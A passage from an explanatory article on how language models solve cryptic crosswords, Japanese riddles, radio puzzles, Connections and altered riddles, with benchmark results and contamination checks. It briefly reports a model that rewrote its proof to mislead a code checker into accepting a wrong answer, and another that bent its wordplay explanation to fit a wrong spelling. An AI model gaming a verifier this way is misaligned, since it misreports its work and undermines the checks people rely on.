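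The strictest split may instead understate a model's ability. Sadallah and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a newer model with about seven billion parameters, on the *Guardian* clues, and it solved 1.2% of the word-initial test set. Without fine-tuning, but with ten worked examples in the prompt, it solved 4.6%. Fine-tuning had made it worse at clues with withheld answers, perhaps because the model had learned to favour words that began like the training answers. T5's 1.1% may understate its ability for the same reason.

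### Prompted models and a code checker

By 2024, researchers could test general models without fine-tuning them. In tests by Sadallah and colleagues, ChatGPT's best score was 9.5%, with three examples in the prompt. They cite psychological studies in which expert solvers scored 99% and self-described amateurs 74%. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 23.5% on Cryptonite and 18.7% on the word-initial test set from *The Guardian*. These clues had been on newspaper websites for years, so some may have been in the models' pretraining data.

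GPT-4 Turbo's score on the *Guardian* clues rose when Saha and colleagues filled in some letters of the answer, as in a partly completed grid. It reached 34% with a quarter of the letters, 53% with half and 76% with 70%. With no letters filled in, 26% of its answers had the wrong number of letters, although the clue gives the length. The models in the study also counted letters less accurately in rare words than in common ones. Saha and colleagues suggest that models learn word lengths from training text.

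Training a model to reason doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers to Cryptonite clues. Its score on 130 new clues made from templates rose from 7.7% to 10.0%, a gain of three clues.

A cryptic clue's wordplay works like a small program that outputs the answer, so in principle a computer can check it. In Andrews and Witteveen's *A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving* (2025), one model proposes 20 answers per clue, another writes the wordplay for each as Python code, and a checker tests the steps. The system set a new record on Cryptonite, but the checker's contribution is less clear. Chatterjee later examined the published code and its recorded results. On 200 validation clues, taking the most frequent proposal gave 56 correct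 answers, while taking the answer with the most successful proofs gave 28. The full system, which uses a proved answer if there is one and otherwise the most frequent proposal, also got 56. On a separate set of 200 test clues, however, adding the checker raised the score from 51 to 65.

The figure of 28 understates how useful the checker was, because a checker used alone gives no answer when no proof succeeds. It is fairer to compare the full system with simply choosing the most frequent proposal. Over both sets, the full system got 121 of 400 correct and the most frequent proposal got 107, with the whole gain coming from one set. The checker probably helped a little, but most of the system's score came from the proposals.

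Chatterjee then tried the checker with a newer model on five clue-answer pairs, and the checker rejected all five, including two with correct answers. For "Finally snap in rage, so agitated (2,5)", the model found the right explanation: the last letter of "snap", plus RAGE and SO, rearranged to make GO SPARE, but the checker had no operation for taking a last letter.

The model could also produce arguments for wrong answers. When asked to prove that the river in the EBRO clue was ERNE, it reversed RE (Royal Engineers) to get ER and added NE for "a position". The checker rejected NE, but its error message gave north-east as a possible meaning. The model then rewrote the step as though the clue contained the words "North-East", and the checker accepted it, although the whole proof failed for a technical reason. Five pairs are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a plausible explanation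 from a strong model is clearly not enough to show that its answer is right.

### Darmok at the Times Championship

Siddhartha Chatterjee, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, built Darmok to solve whole puzzles under tournament conditions. An earlier version took part in the Times Crossword Championship in 2025. It solved two of the three semi-final puzzles in seven minutes but left one clue in the third unsolved, according to PuzzCulture's puzzle-blog report *Darmok* (2026).

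The 2026 version combines four commercial models:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each receive every clue separately, with no letters from other answers.
2. Darmok enters the answers that have enough support and leaves the other clues open.
3. It sends the open clues out again with the letters now in the grid, this time to GPT-5.6 Sol as well. If no more than 100 dictionary words fit those letters, the prompt lists them.
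4. For any clue that remains open, it repeats the process with a list of past *Times* answers that fit.
5. Meanwhile, GPT-6 Astra attempts the whole puzzle in one prompt, and Darmok uses its answers to fill gaps.
6. A final sweep fills any remaining gap with a word that fits the letters.

Each proposed answer gets a support score, which starts at 2 if Gemini proposed it or two models agree on it, and at 1 if only Claude or only GPT-5.6 Sol proposed it. Each crossing answer that survived the previous round adds 1 to 3 points if the shared letter matches and subtracts the same amount if it doesn't. An answer needs at least 2 points to enter the grid, and must outscore any answer it conflicts with. If only Claude proposes PAUPERIZE, for example, the answer stays out of the grid with 1 point until an accepted crossing answer matches one of its letters.

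At the championship on October 10, 2026, Darmok solved all seven puzzles (210 clues) without a mistake. The organisers let it take part outside the official standings. It was faster than every human competitor in each round, even though Chatterjee added up the times of puzzles it solved in parallel. In the final, Darmok took 6 minutes 52 seconds, and the winner, Liam Hughes, took 10 minutes 5 seconds. The fastest human finalist took 8 minutes 9 seconds but made an error.

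Much of Darmok's design guards against the failure of one of its models. In the final, Gemini slowed drastically and ran out of time on 23 of the 30 clues in the opening round. The other models supplied 17 of the 30 answers without it.

Seven puzzles are a small sample, so the daily record is better evidence. Between May 19 and October 9, 2026, Darmok attempted 132 *Times* puzzles, nearly all of them on the morning of publication. All were published after the models' training data ended. Darmok solved 3,844 of 3,876 clues (99.2%), with 5 wrong answers and 27 blanks. Chatterjee was still improving the system for most of that time. In the last 43 days, when the design no longer changed, it solved 1,259 of 1,261 clues.

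After the championship, Chatterjee gave single models the same seven puzzles three times each. Each time, the model received the whole puzzle in one prompt and had no second attempt.

| Model | Perfect solutions out of 21 | Median time | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 4 min 32 s | Nothing |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | 14 min 54 s | Two refusals by a safety filter |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 8 min 54 s | Three timeouts, a server error and an incomplete grid |
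| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 4 min 33 s | Six runs reached the output limit |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 8 min 30 s | Six runs cut off, and some wrong answers |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 4 min 0 s | 89 wrong answers and 53 blanks |

GPT-6 Astra therefore didn't need Darmok to solve these puzzles, and its median time was well below the human champion's. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon also made no mistakes in the runs they completed. Both refusals came from filters that apparently misclassified the clues, which often contain words such as "shot" or "executed". When Chatterjee gave Gemini 4 Argon a higher output limit on the three hardest puzzles, it no longer got cut off, but it made the same error in two of nine runs.

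The 21 perfect runs cover only seven different puzzles, too few to exclude a fairly high failure rate. A model that failed on 35% of such puzzles would still have about a 5% chance (0.65⁷) of solving all seven. GPT-6 Astra also ran in the background on *Mephisto* puzzles, which use much rarer words, and it returned a grid before the rest of Darmok in only 3 of 20 runs. In 14 of the other 17, Darmok finished first and stopped it, so those runs don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have solved the puzzles. Darmok as a whole solved 350 of 360 *Mephisto* clues.

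### New clues, familiar words

Since the daily puzzles were new, no model could have memorised their solutions. Chatterjee also checked for contamination on 16 older puzzles. Without crossing letters, Claude confidently and correctly answered 79% of the clues published before its training data ended and 84% of those published afterwards. The later group has only 87 clues, but there is no sign that Claude benefited from having seen the earlier clues.

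Most answers in the 2026 puzzles have probably appeared before. The half-million clues in Cryptonite have only about 90,000 different answers, or nearly six clues per answer. Chatterjee estimates that between 100,000 and a million published clues come with a reliable explanation of the wordplay. If these were in the pretraining text, a model may have been trained on several explained clues for an answer before being given a new one. In this respect, a new puzzle is closer to the random split than to the disjoint one, and T5 reached 56% on Cryptonite's random split largely by reusing answers.

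Reusing answers seems unlikely to take a solver from there to 99%, and it would help very little with some clues. In the championship final, three of the five finalists got "Wolf trap missing its lowest crosspiece? (5)" wrong. "Wolf" here is a verb meaning "devour". PuzzCulture points out that both SCARF and SNARF can mean this, and both fit the crossing letters S, A and F. The solver has to decide between them by picturing SNARE ("trap") written down the grid and removing the bottom stroke of the E, which leaves an F. Claude proposed SNARF in the opening round, before it had any crossing letters, and all three models that worked on separate clues agreed on it in the next round.

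Alternative spellings provide a similar test. In British grids, many letters belong to only one word, so only the wordplay can settle how that word is spelled. In two *Mephisto* clues, the models gave a more familiar spelling than the one the wordplay required. They answered HOLLOA where the clue built HALLOA from HALL, O and A, and CARDAMOM where the wordplay led to CARDAMUM. Chatterjee picked out these errors afterwards and gave no count of the rare spellings that the models got right, so they don't show how often this happens. But they accounted for two of Darmok's four wrong answers in ten *Mephisto* puzzles, and a third was also a spelling variant, though its clue was ambiguous.

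### Crossing letters and lists of past answers

Crossing letters can make the wordplay less important. If a solver has four letters of an eight-letter word and a list of the dictionary words that fit, the definition may be enough to pick the right one. The models in Darmok often had both crossing letters and such a list, so their scores on full grids don't show how well they handle wordplay.

The opening round is more informative because the models have only the clue. On the 463 clues in the 16 older puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 71% and Claude Fable 5 solved 81%. Most of their failures were timeouts. Gemini was right on 98.5% of the clues it answered, and Claude on 95%. All 16 puzzles appeared after Gemini's training data ended. The comparison with 2021 isn't exact because the clues and scoring differ, but 71% on new clues without crossing letters is far above anything T5 achieved on withheld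 answers.

On a second attempt with crossing letters, the models solved 63 of 71 clues that they had failed to solve in the opening round. They might have solved some of these without the letters, because about a quarter of Gemini's timed-out requests finished within the normal limit when Chatterjee simply repeated them. In a separate comparison, Gemini solved 56% of clues with one known letter, 75% with two and 94% with three. The three groups contained different clues, and those with more letters more often came with a list of candidates, so the difference can't be due to the letters alone.

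Chatterjee also removed one part of Darmok at a time and ran it on the same 463 clues.

| Part removed | Clues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 461 |
| Further attempts with crossing letters | 448 |
| List of past *Times* answers | 460 |
| GPT-6 Astra's attempt at the whole puzzle | 460 |
| Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol | 461 |

Only removing the crossing letters changed the results by more than the normal variation between runs. Without the past answers, Darmok solved one fewer clue, so it wasn't relying on a list of old solutions. In the daily results for the last 43 days, the round with past answers supplied only 6 of the 1,261 answers, and the final sweep, which can also use them, supplied 4.

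The table probably understates how useful the removed parts are, because the remaining parts can compensate for them. When Darmok couldn't retry clues with crossing letters, GPT-6 Astra filled 31 gaps, and it can use crossing letters itself when it works on a whole puzzle. GPT-6 Astra's training data also ran to April 2026, after all 16 puzzles had appeared, so the data may have included some of the solutions. The experiment rules out dependence on an external list, but not on whatever the models memorised from old crosswords during pretraining.

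### The wordplay explanations

At the championship, Darmok gave an explanation of the wordplay for every clue along with the completed grid, but Chatterjee graded only the answers. The score of 210 out of 210 therefore doesn't show how often the models understood the clues correctly, and neither do GPT-6 Astra's 21 perfect runs.

The closest thing to a grade for the models' reasoning is from 2024, when Saha and colleagues had people assess it and found it sound for 74% of the correct answers. The models have changed so much since then that the figure may no longer apply.

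In some of Chatterjee's cases, a model's explanation did not properly support its answer. The clue for PAUPERIZE is "Make poor value bandages more expensive in A&E (9)". PRIZE ("value") wraps around UP ("more expensive"), which is inside A and E. In one run Claude answered PAUPERISE and explained PRISE as a variant spelling of PRIZE, although in British English "prise" means to lever. Claude seems to have adjusted the explanation to fit the more familiar-looking answer. Gemini 4 Argon made the opposite mistake with "Setting last of puzzles put out by Times in competition (7)". It correctly worked out that the S in CONTEST ("competition") should become an X, the multiplication or "times" sign, which gives CONTEXT, but it still answered CONTEST.

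When the models couldn't work out a clue, they sometimes guessed from its general sense. For "Apparently bright high tech warning light went out (5)", the answer is AIRED, from AI and RED. Claude proposed ALERT, which suits a warning light but fits neither the definition nor the wordplay. Its confidence was 82 out of 100, just under the 85 that Darmok requires from Claude. Claude's stated confidence did help to separate solutions from guesses. In the last 43 days of daily puzzles, its answers were right 99.5% of the time when its confidence was 90 or more, 85% of the time in the eighties and 48% in the seventies.

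Asking for an explanation also reduced guessing. When Chatterjee asked Gemini only for an answer and a confidence score, it answered 83% of the clues instead of 72%, but the share of its answers that were correct fell from 98.5% to 90%. Chatterjee suggests that a model that has to explain its answer keeps searching until it finds wordplay that fits or runs out of time. Removing the instructions on how cryptic clues work made no detectable difference, so the models evidently knew the rules already.

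These results suggest that current models usually do work through the wordplay, but the evidence is indirect, since Chatterjee varied the prompts, the crossing letters and the parts of the system without changing the clues. A more direct test would be to change the wordplay, as Rozner and colleagues did in 2021 when they replaced "Bret" with "John". A model that still answered BERT would have to be getting it from the definition.

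## New riddles, radio puzzles and word-grouping games

Unlike cryptic clues, riddles and radio puzzles usually don't contain instructions for building the answer, so the solver has to think of possible answers, sometimes dozens, and recognise the right one. A model may be good at finding candidates and bad at recognising the right one, or the reverse, and the percentage of correct answers doesn't show which. Multiple-choice tests such as BRAINTEASER, a 2023 collection of lateral-thinking puzzles, only require the model to recognise the answer. Several newer tests make the model find the answer itself, and in some cases researchers have also searched the model's written reasoning to see where an attempt went wrong.

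### Japanese children's riddles

*Nazonazo* are short riddles that most Japanese people know from childhood. A famous one asks which *pan* (bread) is a *pan* but can't be eaten. The answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. A solver naturally thinks of kinds of bread first, but has to look for other words that contain the sound *pan*.

Confirming this answer is harder than it looks. *Tanpan* ("shorts") also contains *pan* and isn't edible. The wording doesn't exclude it, and people accept the frying pan mainly because it is the traditional answer. Other riddles let solvers check their answers. In one common type, a letter from a raccoon dog reads *takutarutama*. The animal's name, *tanuki*, can also mean "without *ta*". Removing every *ta* leaves *kuruma*, "car", and a solver who ends up with a real word can be fairly confident.

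In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models on 201 nazonazo from a public website. Some of the riddles depend on puns or hidden instructions, others on digits that sound like words when read aloud, and others on taking a written character apart. Each model had one attempt per riddle, with no web search or worked examples. For comparison, 126 people each tried 20 riddles drawn from a subset of 120.

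On that subset, the people averaged 52.9%, the reasoning models 17.6% and the other models 7.6%. The models were told to write only the answer, so those without built-in reasoning couldn't work through the problem in writing first, which probably explains part of their disadvantage. In a smaller experiment, worked examples that included the reasoning raised the scores of all four models tested, though the increase was statistically significant for only two.

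Scores varied widely between models. On all 201 riddles, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 11%, DeepSeek R1 23%, Claude Opus 4 30% and Grok 4 38%. GPT-5, the newest and best model in the study, scored within the margin of error around the human average (46.6% to 59.2%) on the 120 riddles. Scores generally improved with newer models but not with larger ones. The study includes no model from 2026, so its averages are a poor guide to how the models people use now would perform.

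The human average of 53% doesn't describe a typical participant, because scores peaked at 0 and at 20 out of 20. Mizumoto and colleagues relate this to insight problems, where the answer tends to come suddenly or not at all. But that would better explain all-or-nothing results on single riddles than on whole sets of twenty. The survey ran online and the riddles were on a public website, so some participants may have known or looked up the answers, and others may not have tried.

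The answers were one click away from the riddles, so the training data could have included them too. Mizumoto and colleagues reply that memorisation would have produced much higher scores. This is persuasive for a model that solved a tenth of the riddles, but less so for GPT-5, which may have memorised the answers to some of the riddles it solved.

### Right answers that the models dropped

Four of the reasoning models produced written reasoning, which Mizumoto and colleagues searched for the correct answer. They often found it in attempts that ended with a wrong answer. They call it a verification failure when the correct answer comes up in a model's reasoning but the model keeps looking and gives a different one.

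| Model | Correct | Wrong, with the right answer in the reasoning | Wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72 | 48 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61 | 35 | 105 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42 | 48 | 109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 9 | 163 |

These cases make up 39% of Grok 4's errors but 5% of Gemini's. If Grok 4 had settled on the right answer whenever it appeared in its reasoning, it would have solved 62% of the riddles it answered instead of 37%. Even so, all four models made most of their errors on riddles where the right answer never appeared in their reasoning.

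The counts come from a search for the exact wording of the answer, so they can be too low or too high. The search misses correct ideas expressed in different words, which is why Mizumoto and colleagues treat the rates as a lower bound. But it also counts answers that the model never really considered or rejected, such as one that appeared by chance in a long list of candidates or an everyday word used for another purpose. DeepSeek R1 also has 42 correct answers under the automatic scoring used for the table, but 46 under the study's main scoring. A few of its 48 apparent rejections may therefore have been acceptable answers in a form that the program didn't recognise.

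Mizumoto and colleagues also see the verification failures as evidence against memorisation, since a model that remembered an answer ought to accept it more readily. That argument applies only to the riddles the models got wrong, so it doesn't show how they solved the others.

### The Sunday Puzzle

The American radio programme behind the "brisket" puzzle sets a challenge every Sunday, and listeners have until Thursday to send in a solution. Wu and colleagues built a test from 594 of these challenges. One asks for a famous person with the initials M.C. whose first initial and last name can be rearranged to spell the person's field. The answer is Michael Caine, since M and CAINE make CINEMA, but the puzzle doesn't limit the search to actors.

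The programme also has easier puzzles for contestants to solve live on air. For example, a contestant might have to rearrange either "peek" or "retain" into a synonym of the other ("keep"). One weekly challenge is to name a major American city of ten letters that can be rearranged into two five-letter synonyms (Sacramento, which makes "scent" and "aroma"). Both puzzles use anagrams and synonyms, but the weekly one doesn't supply the words. On the live questions, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 78% and GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, scored 66%. The gap grew from 12 points to 31 on the weekly challenges, so reasoning seems to help most when the solver has to search for candidates.

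The main results on the weekly challenges point the same way.

| Model | Solved |
|---|---|
| o1 | 61% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, without reasoning | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides the clearest comparison because it is a single model with two modes. It had the same general knowledge in both, so the extra 27 points must come from how it used that knowledge. DeepSeek R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with further training in reasoning. Wu and colleagues point out that developers train such models to reason about mathematics and code, so their improvement on word puzzles is a case of generalisation.

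The published version, *ReasoningWeekly* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025), extends the set to 613 puzzles, and o1 still performs well ahead of the other reasoning models.

The puzzles and their answers are in public transcripts, and Wu and colleagues think it quite likely that the models trained on them. They compared scores on puzzles from before and after December 2024 and found no statistically significant difference. But there is only one new puzzle a week, so the later group was small and the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

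### How the models gave up

DeepSeek R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 of the puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so on 18. One puzzle asks for an eight-letter, three-syllable word that has an I in each syllable but no I sound. Five hundred listeners sent in the right answer, "daiquiri". R1 answered "queueing" after calling it "a stretch" in its reasoning. It had evidently detected that the word didn't fit, but it had no better answer.

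Another puzzle asks for a famous person with three names. The first and last letters of each name, in order, spell the name of a European city and lake. R1 and Claude both correctly identified Lugano, but R1 concluded that a matching person's name was unlikely to exist, and Claude stopped because the search space was too large. No model in the study found the answer, the American journalist Lulu Garcia-Navarro.

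Longer reasoning helped only up to a point. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking stopped improving at about 10,000 tokens, and R1 somewhat later but well short of 20,000. Beyond a certain length, both models stopped producing new candidates and went back over old ones. On 50 puzzles, R1 reached its limit of 32,768 tokens at least once without finishing its reasoning. On the "brisket" puzzle, which was among the worst, it failed to finish five of ten attempts.

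Starting again from scratch worked better. When R1 attempted every puzzle ten times, it solved 62% of them at least once, compared with its average of 36%. This is about the same as o1's score from single attempts, but R1 could match o1 in practice only if someone, or the model itself, picked out the right attempt.

R1 was good at recognising a correct response when it had only two to choose from. Wu and colleagues showed it one correct and one wrong response to each of 242 puzzles that it had solved in some attempts and failed in others. It chose the correct one 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For another 69 puzzles, which R1 had never solved, the correct response came from o1, and R1 chose it in 66 cases (96%). DeepSeek-V3 was right 80% of the time on the larger group and 75% on the smaller one.

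R1 therefore had enough knowledge to confirm many answers that it couldn't find. But choosing between two responses can be easy even for a model that is bad at checking answers. Some of R1's wrong responses included a statement that the answer broke the puzzle's rules, and a model could reject one of those without checking the alternative carefully.

### Why riddles are harder to check

DeepSeek R1 apparently abandoned the right answer to 48 nazonazo riddles, yet it recognised the right answer to nearly every radio puzzle when Wu and colleagues showed it the answer. Differences between the puzzles and between the tests seem a better explanation than a weaker model, since the riddle study used a later version of R1.

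A radio puzzle usually comes with conditions that a solver can check letter by letter. If the answer must have eight letters and an I in each syllable, "daiquiri" fits and "stirrup" fails both conditions. A riddle about an inedible *pan* gives the solver much less to check. A model may produce *furaipan*, have no decisive reason to prefer it to *tanpan*, and keep searching.

The models also had different tasks, since R1 had to choose between two finished responses in the radio test, whereas in the riddle test it had to notice a right answer among its own passing ideas, with nothing to indicate when to stop. Something similar did happen in ten responses to the radio puzzles, where R1 found a good answer and then spent a long time on wrong alternatives before returning to it. One puzzle asks for a well-known category of seven things, none of which ends in a letter later than E. R1 thought of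 the continents and saw that they fit, but then wrote three times as much about other categories before giving that answer.

The scoring may have widened the gap. Wu and colleagues gave credit if the correct phrase appeared anywhere in the final response, so a model could score by hedging between two answers. The riddle test required the answer alone. A fairer comparison would give R1 each riddle it had failed, along with the correct answer and its own wrong one, and count how often it chose correctly. If it did as well as on the radio puzzles, the riddle failures would have more to do with when R1 stops than with how well it judges an answer.

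### Connections

In Connections, a daily game from *The New York Times*, the player receives sixteen words and has to sort them into four groups of four, each with something in common. Many words fit more than one group. A smaller game with two groups shows the problem:

BASS, HEEL, LACE, PERCH, PIKE, SKATE, SOLE, TONGUE

Five of these words are fish. A player who chooses BASS, PERCH, PIKE and SOLE has four real fish, but the remaining words, HEEL, LACE, SKATE and TONGUE, don't form a group. SOLE is a decoy that belongs with the parts of a shoe. Finding four fish is easy, but the player also has to recognise that four words can share a category and still be the wrong group, and the only way to tell is to check the words left over. A solver that groups words by how strongly they are associated has no reason to make that check.

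In a 2024 study of more than 400 Connections games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than any other model but fully solved only 18%, according to Stony Brook University's *New York Times Connections Game Defeats the Best AI Models* (2024). Later models scored much higher. Lech Mazur, a developer who runs his own benchmarks, makes the game harder by adding decoys, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.8% on this version in late 2025. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter on benchmark results, reported that GLM-5.2 took the lead in a Connections ranking of "older models" in June 2026, with 92.7%.

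Solutions to past games are easy to find online, and extra decoys don't stop a model from recalling the original groups. Games newer than a model's training data would therefore be a better test. Still, exposure to the solutions is unlikely to fully explain models' results. Many of the games in the 2024 study were probably online before Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished training, and it still failed most of them.

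### Three clues for one Dutch word

A Dutch test from 2026 combines the open search of a riddle with the decoys of Connections. One puzzle gives three clues, which are a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, the surname of the coach Dick Advocaat, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch word for a lawyer. Each pair of clues also fits a wrong answer, so a solver who stops checking after two can easily settle on the wrong word. "Rose" fits the coach (Marco Rose) and the drink, *boer* ("farmer") fits the profession and another coach, Frank de Boer, and *kardinaal* fits the drink and the profession.

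The puzzle comes from *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026). Its puzzles were drawn from 97,707 disambiguation pages on Dutch Wikipedia, which list the different things that share a name. Automatic filters removed all but 2,087. A curator, who discussed difficult cases with a colleague, then discarded puzzles with obscure clues, more than one obvious answer, or an answer that would survive translation. The test uses 200 of the 222 that remained. Nine native speakers provided three attempts at each puzzle.

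| Solver | Without reasoning | With maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.0% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B, the best open model tested | 39.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.9% | 88.8% |

The division into columns applies only to the models. Two people attempted all 200 puzzles, and the better of them scored 61%, well below GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also solved about 31 of the 43 puzzles that nobody had solved.

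The models may have trained on the Wikipedia pages behind the clues. To find out how much that could help, van Noord and Voors gave a simple keyword-search program the original descriptions for all 2,087 candidate words. It ranked the right word first for 69% of the puzzles. A model that had memorised those descriptions could therefore solve many puzzles by matching words, without reasoning about their senses. Van Noord and Voors respond that the open models had probably seen Wikipedia too and still scored below 40%. But those models are fairly small and may have retained less of it.

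The effect of reasoning is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19 points higher when it could reason, and Luna 25 points higher, although their stored knowledge was the same. Some of the gain may come from better recall, since a model that lists more candidates is more likely to reach one it has memorised. With reasoning, Sol solved 10% of the puzzles from one clue, 63% from two and 89% from all three. It evidently combines the clues, although the 63% also means that many puzzles need the third clue less than their makers intended.

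Puzzles that were easy for people were mostly easy for the models too. GPT-4.1 solved 79% of the puzzles that all three people got right and 31% of those that all three got wrong. The familiarity of the answer had the most consistent influence. Answers that occur often in Dutch news were easier for the models (a correlation of 0.45) and for people (0.34). Both also did better on words whose Wikipedia pages have more readers, or whose disambiguation page lists more meanings. The length of the clues and the frequency of the words in them made little difference.

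Such a frequency effect is weak evidence that a model has memorised answers, since people show much the same effect on the Dutch puzzles, presumably because a familiar word comes to mind sooner. Phi-3 Mini showed the effect on rebuses and T5 on crosswords, but the stronger evidence of memorisation in both models was their low scores on words missing from their fine-tuning data.

People and models differed more in how they failed. Van Noord and Voors went through the 79 puzzles that the better of the two full-test participants got wrong on the first marking. The participant had left 47 blank and, on another 31, given a word that fit only one or two of the clues. Of the 28 GPT-5.6 Sol answers marked wrong in the same check, three were valid alternatives and 16 fit only one or two clues. Another seven were blank because the model ran out of tokens, usually after cycling through the same candidates.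 Since the prompt asked for a word, it isn't clear whether Sol overlooked the clue that didn't fit or gave its best guess despite the mismatch, as R1 did with "queueing".

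## Familiar riddles with the trick removed

The puzzles so far mostly test whether a model can find an answer it hasn't memorised. A famous riddle with its trick removed tests whether a model still gives the memorised answer when that answer no longer fits. Fascendini and colleagues, who wrote the cowboy pair described earlier, gave 30 such pairs of real and altered riddles to nine language models and 100 people. The models did much better on the real riddles, while the people did better on the altered ones.

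### Thirty pairs

Fascendini and colleagues collected riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a plain reading gives the answer. They call the altered versions "riddle riddles".

| Original | Answer | Altered version | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday | Sunday is his horse | He leaves on Monday | Monday comes one night after Sunday |
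| It has keys but can't open locks | A piano | It has keys and can open locks | A locksmith |
| Two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each | They are a grandfather, a father and a son | They catch four fish | There are four people |
| A girl is using a book that she isn't reading or holding and that isn't open | She is sitting on it | She is reading it, holding it, and it is open | She is reading it |

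The cowboy riddle appears here as the models received it, with Sunday instead of Friday and a stay of one night. The original looks impossible if both Sundays are days of the week, which pushes the solver towards the answer that Sunday is the horse's name. Fascendini and colleagues also accepted a literal solution, in which the cowboy arrives at midnight and leaves on Sunday morning.

Each model received all 60 questions ten times, in separate requests that asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the 5,400 responses and noted whether each one used a trick or took the question at face value. A person independently graded 240 of the responses and mostly agreed with the model's grades. The human participants, recruited through Princeton University, each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

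On average, the models solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. The people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test.

| Model | Originals solved | Altered riddles solved | Originals recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
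| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 63 and went from the best score to the worst. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average on the altered riddles would be about 46%.

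The models used a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. They did use tricks less often on the altered riddles than on the originals, in 50% of their answers compared with 83%. For people, the figure fell from 63% on the originals to 12% on the altered versions.

The comparison with people isn't quite fair. Fascendini and colleagues left out the 8 of 600 human answers where the participant already knew the riddle, but didn't do the same for the models, even though many of the riddles were very familiar to them. Someone who has never heard the trick can't be misled by remembering it, so the 80.5% doesn't measure how well people would do on altered versions of riddles they know by heart. The participants also saw both kinds of riddle in one sitting and could notice that some questions were plain, while the models received each question on its own.

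### What the models remembered

Fascendini and colleagues tested which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking them to continue it word for word. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by its longest sequence of words in common with the real text, and counted 0.8 or more as almost word for word. All nine models could complete the riddle about something that speaks without a mouth and hears without ears (an echo), but there were others that none of them could complete.

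The models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the originals (a correlation of 0.88 across the nine models). In an analysis of individual riddles, when a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were only 0.76 times as high. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For a model with a 50% chance on both versions, this would mean about a 59% chance on the original and a 43% chance on the altered version.

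These effects are modest, but they go in opposite directions, as we'd expect if the models were partly retrieving answers. If the well-remembered riddles were simply easier, their altered versions should not have been harder.

Still, remembering a riddle doesn't force a model to give the old answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 13 of the 30 originals almost word for word, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered riddles and Claude solved 35%. The two models must differ in something besides memory, which the experiment doesn't identify. It may be how thoroughly they compare a remembered answer with the question.

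### Quick answers and debatable ones

According to Fascendini and colleagues, no model used an extended reasoning mode. They turned this mode off for Qwen because its requests kept timing out, and left the other models on their default settings. The scores therefore measure only quick answers. With extended reasoning, a model might well avoid errors such as missing that Monday follows Sunday.

Some of the expected answers are also debatable. One original riddle asks what the end of Christmas is, and the answer is the letter S. The altered version asks when the end of Christmas is, and the expected answer is December 25. A model that answered "Twelfth Night", in early January, would have read the question literally but presumably been marked wrong. Another asks whether you can spell "that" without any T's. The expected answer, "no, because the word 'that' contains a T", is meant to be the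 literal reading, but it treats "that" as the word to spell, which is the trick in the original.

Fascendini and colleagues found that some altered riddles, including the cowboy one, also had a valid trick answer, and they accepted these answers in their main results. For example, a model was marked correct if it said that the horse was named Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday. When they regraded everything, accepting only the intended answers, the models still did much worse on the altered riddles. The debatable items therefore can't explain the overall gap, though with only 30 pairs they do make the scores of individual models less precise.

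### Misquoted riddles

A more serious objection is that the models may have taken the altered riddles for mistakes. One original describes something that lives when you feed it and dies when you give it water, and the answer is fire. In the altered version it thrives on water, and the answer is a plant. Someone who types this into a chatbot may well have misremembered the original, and a helpful listener might answer the question they meant to ask. The altered cowboy riddle still ends with "How is this possible?", although there is nothing to explain about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves the next day.

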